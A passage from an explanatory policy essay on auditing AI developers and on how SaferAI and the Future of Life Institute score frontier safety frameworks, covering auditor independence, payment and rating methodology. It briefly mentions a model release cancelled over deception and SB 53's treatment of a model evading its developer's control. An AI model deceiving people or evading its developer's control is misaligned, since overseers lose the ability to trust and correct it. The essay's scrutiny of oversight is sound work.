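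Accountants make a simpler distinction that would suit a risk-benefit determination. They give "reasonable assurance" when they state that a company's figures are fairly presented, and "limited assurance" when they do less work and state only that nothing they saw suggested the figures were wrong. A reviewer could justify giving limited assurance on the $40 million above, but nobody could honestly give reasonable assurance on Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons while its high end is 400 times its low end.

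Auditors also need rules to check a company's judgement against. Accountants have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, but AI companies have none on when saving time counts as a public benefit or whether they may include the value of staying ahead of their rivals. Brundage and colleagues focus on safety and security, so their proposal wouldn't supply these rules by itself.

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) for a check inside the company as well. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, not to the executives whose work they examine. They could test whether safeguards work as described, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

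An internal audit team would have had a good chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters that left some contractors' conversations unchecked for almost a year. It could have traced a sample of conversations through the system to see whether the filters ran. An outside reviewer who reads a Risk Report learns only that the company says it has filters. But the company pays its internal auditors, and the public normally doesn't see their findings, so they can't replace an outside review.

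#### Who pays, and who chooses?

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put independent board members in charge of hiring auditors, and created a body to inspect auditors' work.

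By that standard, Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator for Anthropic, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services based on Claude. Anthropic's update lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and its policy for formal reviews bars organisations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic. The policy doesn't mention friends or a shared office, the ties METR has disclosed.

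The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, the state assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

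AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the reviewers. A company could then no longer replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. METR's refusal of payment doesn't prevent this, because METR still needs Anthropic to give it access for this work. Anthropic's policy reduces the risk a little by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its choice of formal reviewers.

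Random assignment is difficult while so few people can do the work. METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could affect what the public knows about both. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A regulator that assigned reviewers too strictly might get independent people who don't understand the evidence. It could start by pairing experienced evaluators with newer ones, who would also learn from the work.

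Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are an attractive target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies will cite such incidents when they refuse access. A developer can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work on its own machines, as Anthropic does with METR's team, but the evaluators then depend on the company they are assessing for their equipment.

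## What do ratings of safety frameworks measure?

Outside reviewers need a company's permission to see its private evidence, but anyone can grade what it publishes. Several nonprofits now grade AI developers' safety frameworks, and the grades mostly measure how much a company has written down about managing risk. Companies get very little credit for explaining why a model's benefits justify its risks. Under the most detailed system, a company could raise its score by announcing a dangerously lax limit.

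### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They published the scores in December 2025 and revised them in March 2026.

SaferAI rated companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, what safeguards it uses, and how it governs these decisions. The criteria come from SaferAI's risk management framework, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. For example, banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so SaferAI checks whether an AI developer has promised to have them too.

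SaferAI scores each company on each criterion from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its commitment is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may". SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. The last column below shows the totals without the governance group.

| Company | Total | Risk tolerance only | Total without governance |
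|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 8% |

The median total is 18%. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, and got 51%, but its own scores and weights give about 54%. For the group of criteria on acceptable risk, SaferAI reports a ceiling of 28%. That is OpenAI's score, although Meta scored higher on risk tolerance and G42 on security targets. Combining the best score on each criterion gives about 39%. Anyone can find this mistake because SaferAI publishes its weights.

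The correction affects one of SaferAI's conclusions. SaferAI found a gap of only 11 percentage points between the median and the ceiling in this group, compared with 55 in governance. It suggested that good governance practices exist but few companies adopt them, while good methods for setting acceptable risk may not exist yet. The corrected ceiling doubles the gap in this group to 22 points, so companies could learn more from each other than SaferAI thought. But the ceiling for risk tolerance alone remains only about 23%, so SaferAI's explanation still holds there.

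### One score, step by step

Meta has the highest score for risk tolerance. SaferAI calculated this score from five criteria, whose weights add up to slightly less than 100% because SaferAI rounds a third to 33%.

| What SaferAI looks for | Weight | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| A stated tolerance for each risk, at least in words | 26.4% | 75% |
| A probability attached to each tolerance | 26.4% | 10% |
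| Both probability and severity in numbers | 26.4% | 0% |
| Consultation with the public or regulators | 10% | 0% |
| A justification for accepting more risk than other industries do | 10% | 0% |

Meta earned its 75% by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. It earned the 10% for expressing a hope that its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". The weighted total is

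0.264 × 75% + 0.264 × 10% ≈ 22%.

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its group, and the group makes up a quarter of the total score. Meta's 22% for risk tolerance contributes about 2 points to its overall score of 21%. A perfect score for risk tolerance would contribute less than 9 points.

### Less than one point for a justification

The criterion in the last row of that table is the only one of the 65 that explicitly concerns benefits. If a company accepts more risk than the nuclear or aviation industry does, SaferAI wants it to explain why, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis showing that the benefits offset the extra risk. All twelve companies scored 0% on this criterion, and full marks would have added 0.9 points to a company's total.

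The criterion fits oddly with the industries it refers to, because SaferAI would give an AI developer credit for an argument that a nuclear regulator would probably reject. It also depends on the rows above it, because a company that hasn't stated a risk tolerance can't show how far its tolerance differs from anyone else's.

Benefits come up indirectly in a few other scores. SaferAI praised Google for giving reasons for its security levels, some of which concern possible harm to innovation. But it lowered Google's score for risk tolerance, partly because version 3.0 of its framework describes balancing safety with innovation without giving a method for doing so. OpenAI got 75% on a criterion about public reporting, partly because it promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but the whole criterion is worth only about 0.4 points.

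These scores don't cover Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations, because SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. A new assessment could give Anthropic some credit for promising to write them. It wouldn't consider the determinations, since SaferAI reads only the frameworks and not the reports that companies write under them, so Anthropic would get the same score whether it wrote two sentences or a page of estimates and alternatives.

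### How a lax number could raise a score

xAI's framework focuses on requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. SaferAI gave it partial credit for naming the size of the harm and pointed out that xAI hadn't defined "non-trivial".

Suppose xAI defined it as 10% a year and applied the same tolerance to loss of control, which it currently leaves out. xAI could then get full marks on the first three criteria in the table above. Its score for risk tolerance would rise from 13% to 79%, and its total from 16% to about 22%, ahead of both Meta and Google. A limit of 0.01% a year would earn the same marks. Failing to justify a limit as lax as 10% wouldn't lower xAI's score, because it already gets 0% for justification.

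A lax risk tolerance could even raise a company's score elsewhere in the rating. SaferAI gives up to 3.25 points for showing that safeguards keep risk below the company's tolerance, which is much easier with a tolerance of 10% than with one of 0.01%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company can satisfy their criteria with processes that are "overly permissive". They also argue that an explicit tolerance makes later weakening visible. That is a good reason to give credit for a number, since critics would immediately attack a 10% limit but would find nothing to attack in "non-trivial". But someone who sees only the total score would think that xAI had become safer.

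SaferAI could give higher marks for stricter limits, but it would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most experts in Schuett's survey wanted a broad panel to make that decision. Printing each company's limit next to its score would be simpler.

### Graders who use their judgement

A grader with more discretion could mark down a bad limit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives graders that discretion. It proposes seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators, and six grades from A to F, but doesn't grade any company.

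Under one criterion, credibility, graders judge whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. They look for a clear causal chain from the company's thresholds and safeguards to acceptable risk, evidence for each link, and agreement among experts. They also judge whether the company's risk thresholds are justifiable, so they could give a 10% limit a poor grade. However, Alaga and colleagues note that no universal standard for acceptable risk exists and that each developer currently sets its own. Two graders could therefore disagree about the same limit for good reasons.

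Graders take costs into account under a second criterion, robustness, which includes safety margins and backup safeguards. Alaga and his co-authors tell them to consider that an extra measure may cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. This resembles the proportionality test in ALARP, except that the grader weighs the cost and the company doesn't have to show its own calculation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also relies on judgement and covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, and seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas.

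| | SaferAI | Governance centre's rubric | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades? | Its own researchers | Outside researchers or auditors | Seven outside experts |
| On what evidence? | Published frameworks | Frameworks, plus confidential material in an audit | Public documents, test results and a company survey |
| How are criteria weighted? | Fixed weights | No weights | At each expert's discretion |
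| What can outsiders check? | Every score and the reasons for it | No grades to check yet | The evidence and average grades, but not each expert's grades |

Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In its summary, the institute praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework, solid evaluations and transparency, but doesn't mention the company's risk-benefit determination. It recommends that Anthropic restore its promises to pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

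Some of the index's 37 indicators have little to do with how a company manages risk. A company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. A company might reject that ban and still weigh benefits and risks carefully.

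### Would another rater give the same score?

SaferAI and the institute's experts ranked the safety frameworks of the five companies they both assessed in almost the same order. The experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI's order differs only in putting Meta one point ahead of Google. This similarity is reassuring, but the two ratings are not fully independent, because the index assesses frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, considered safety research and other conduct as well as the text of the frameworks, and gave Google 20% and Meta only 5%.

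SaferAI and the institute agree on the order of the companies but apply very different standards. One company got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the institute, and changes to its policy between the two assessments probably don't fully explain the gap.

Neither group has published a measure of how often its raters agree. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show whether a second team working separately would have given similar scores.

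SaferAI's revision gives some idea of how much its ratings depend on judgement. One criterion is whether a company promises to pause development if its safeguards fall short. An older set of scores in the appendix gives Meta 75% and OpenAI 25% on this criterion, while the revised text gives both 50%. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google changed their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's and OpenAI's scores apparently changed because the raters reconsidered. This change alone moved Meta's score on acceptable risk from 30% to 27% and OpenAI's from 25% to 28%, reversing their order.

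Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade in the index fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its average was 2.28 and a C+ required 2.3. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, about three slightly better grades out of 42 would have kept it at a C+.

SaferAI's ranking is less reliable for companies with similar totals than for those far apart, because the choice of weights can change their order. Anthropic leads because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other groups of criteria sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third to fifth if governance didn't count at all. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which probably brought the text closer to SaferAI's criteria. No plausible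 weights would bring Cohere or Naver near the top.

### Frameworks that companies break or rewrite

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. The model also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues use the missing model card to show that a framework can overstate what a company does. A company may also be more careful in private than its framework suggests.

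Anthropic's framework was similarly misleading for much of 2025. It scored highest for safeguards while the company's biological-weapons filters were not running on some contractors' conversations. Nobody could have learned about the gap from the text. A rater also could not have predicted from OpenAI's framework that the company would cancel the release of GPT-6.1 over deception.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered research papers and other public documents as well as frameworks. It later narrowed the scope because large companies publish more than small ones and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer but less informative about how companies act.

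Scores also go out of date quickly. Since SaferAI's assessment, Meta has published a second version of its framework, OpenAI has announced a rewrite, and Anthropic has replaced its promise to keep absolute risk acceptable. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50% for its old commitment to pause, which added 1.6 points to its total. If Anthropic lost all of that credit and nothing else changed, it would fall just behind OpenAI. Full marks for justifying its risks would recover only 0.9 points, so SaferAI's weights favour a commitment to pause over an explanation of why the risks are justified. That is defensible, but a reader who prefers honest explanations to promises a company may not keep would choose different weights.

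### Have ratings changed any framework?

SaferAI and Alaga's team both hope that public grades will push companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none is about AI frameworks. Two are about how a company's social record helps it recruit, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and the fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren.

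Both companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment lost marks on several criteria. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed many promises from "would" to "may". Google had defined one of its thresholds for AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0, it removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". METR could challenge Anthropic's claims about a similar threshold because Anthropic had kept its number. There is no sign that the ratings stopped xAI or Google from weakening their frameworks, though the companies might have weakened them more without ratings.

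Meta is the most promising case of a company changing its framework in response to ratings, but it also had to comply with a new law. SaferAI criticised its framework for not mentioning loss of control, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with provisions on loss of control. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+. California's SB 53, which counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, had taken effect that January. The institute also notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

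In December 2025, SaferAI gave every company 0% for justifying its risk with benefits. Anthropic promised a risk-benefit determination two months later, but the timing is probably a coincidence. Anthropic explained the change by pointing to its competitors, and it didn't promise what SaferAI's criterion requires, a justification for accepting more risk than other industries do.

SaferAI clearly influenced G42's framework, but it did so by helping to write it. Such advice may well be more effective than a public grade, though it means SaferAI is grading a framework it helped write.

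To test the effect of publicity, a rater could write new criteria, score every company on all of them, and publish a random half while keeping the rest private for a year. If companies then improved more on the published half, the law and the general growth of safety practices probably wouldn't explain the difference, because they would affect both halves about equally. The rater would still have to check whether the companies had changed what they do or only what they write.
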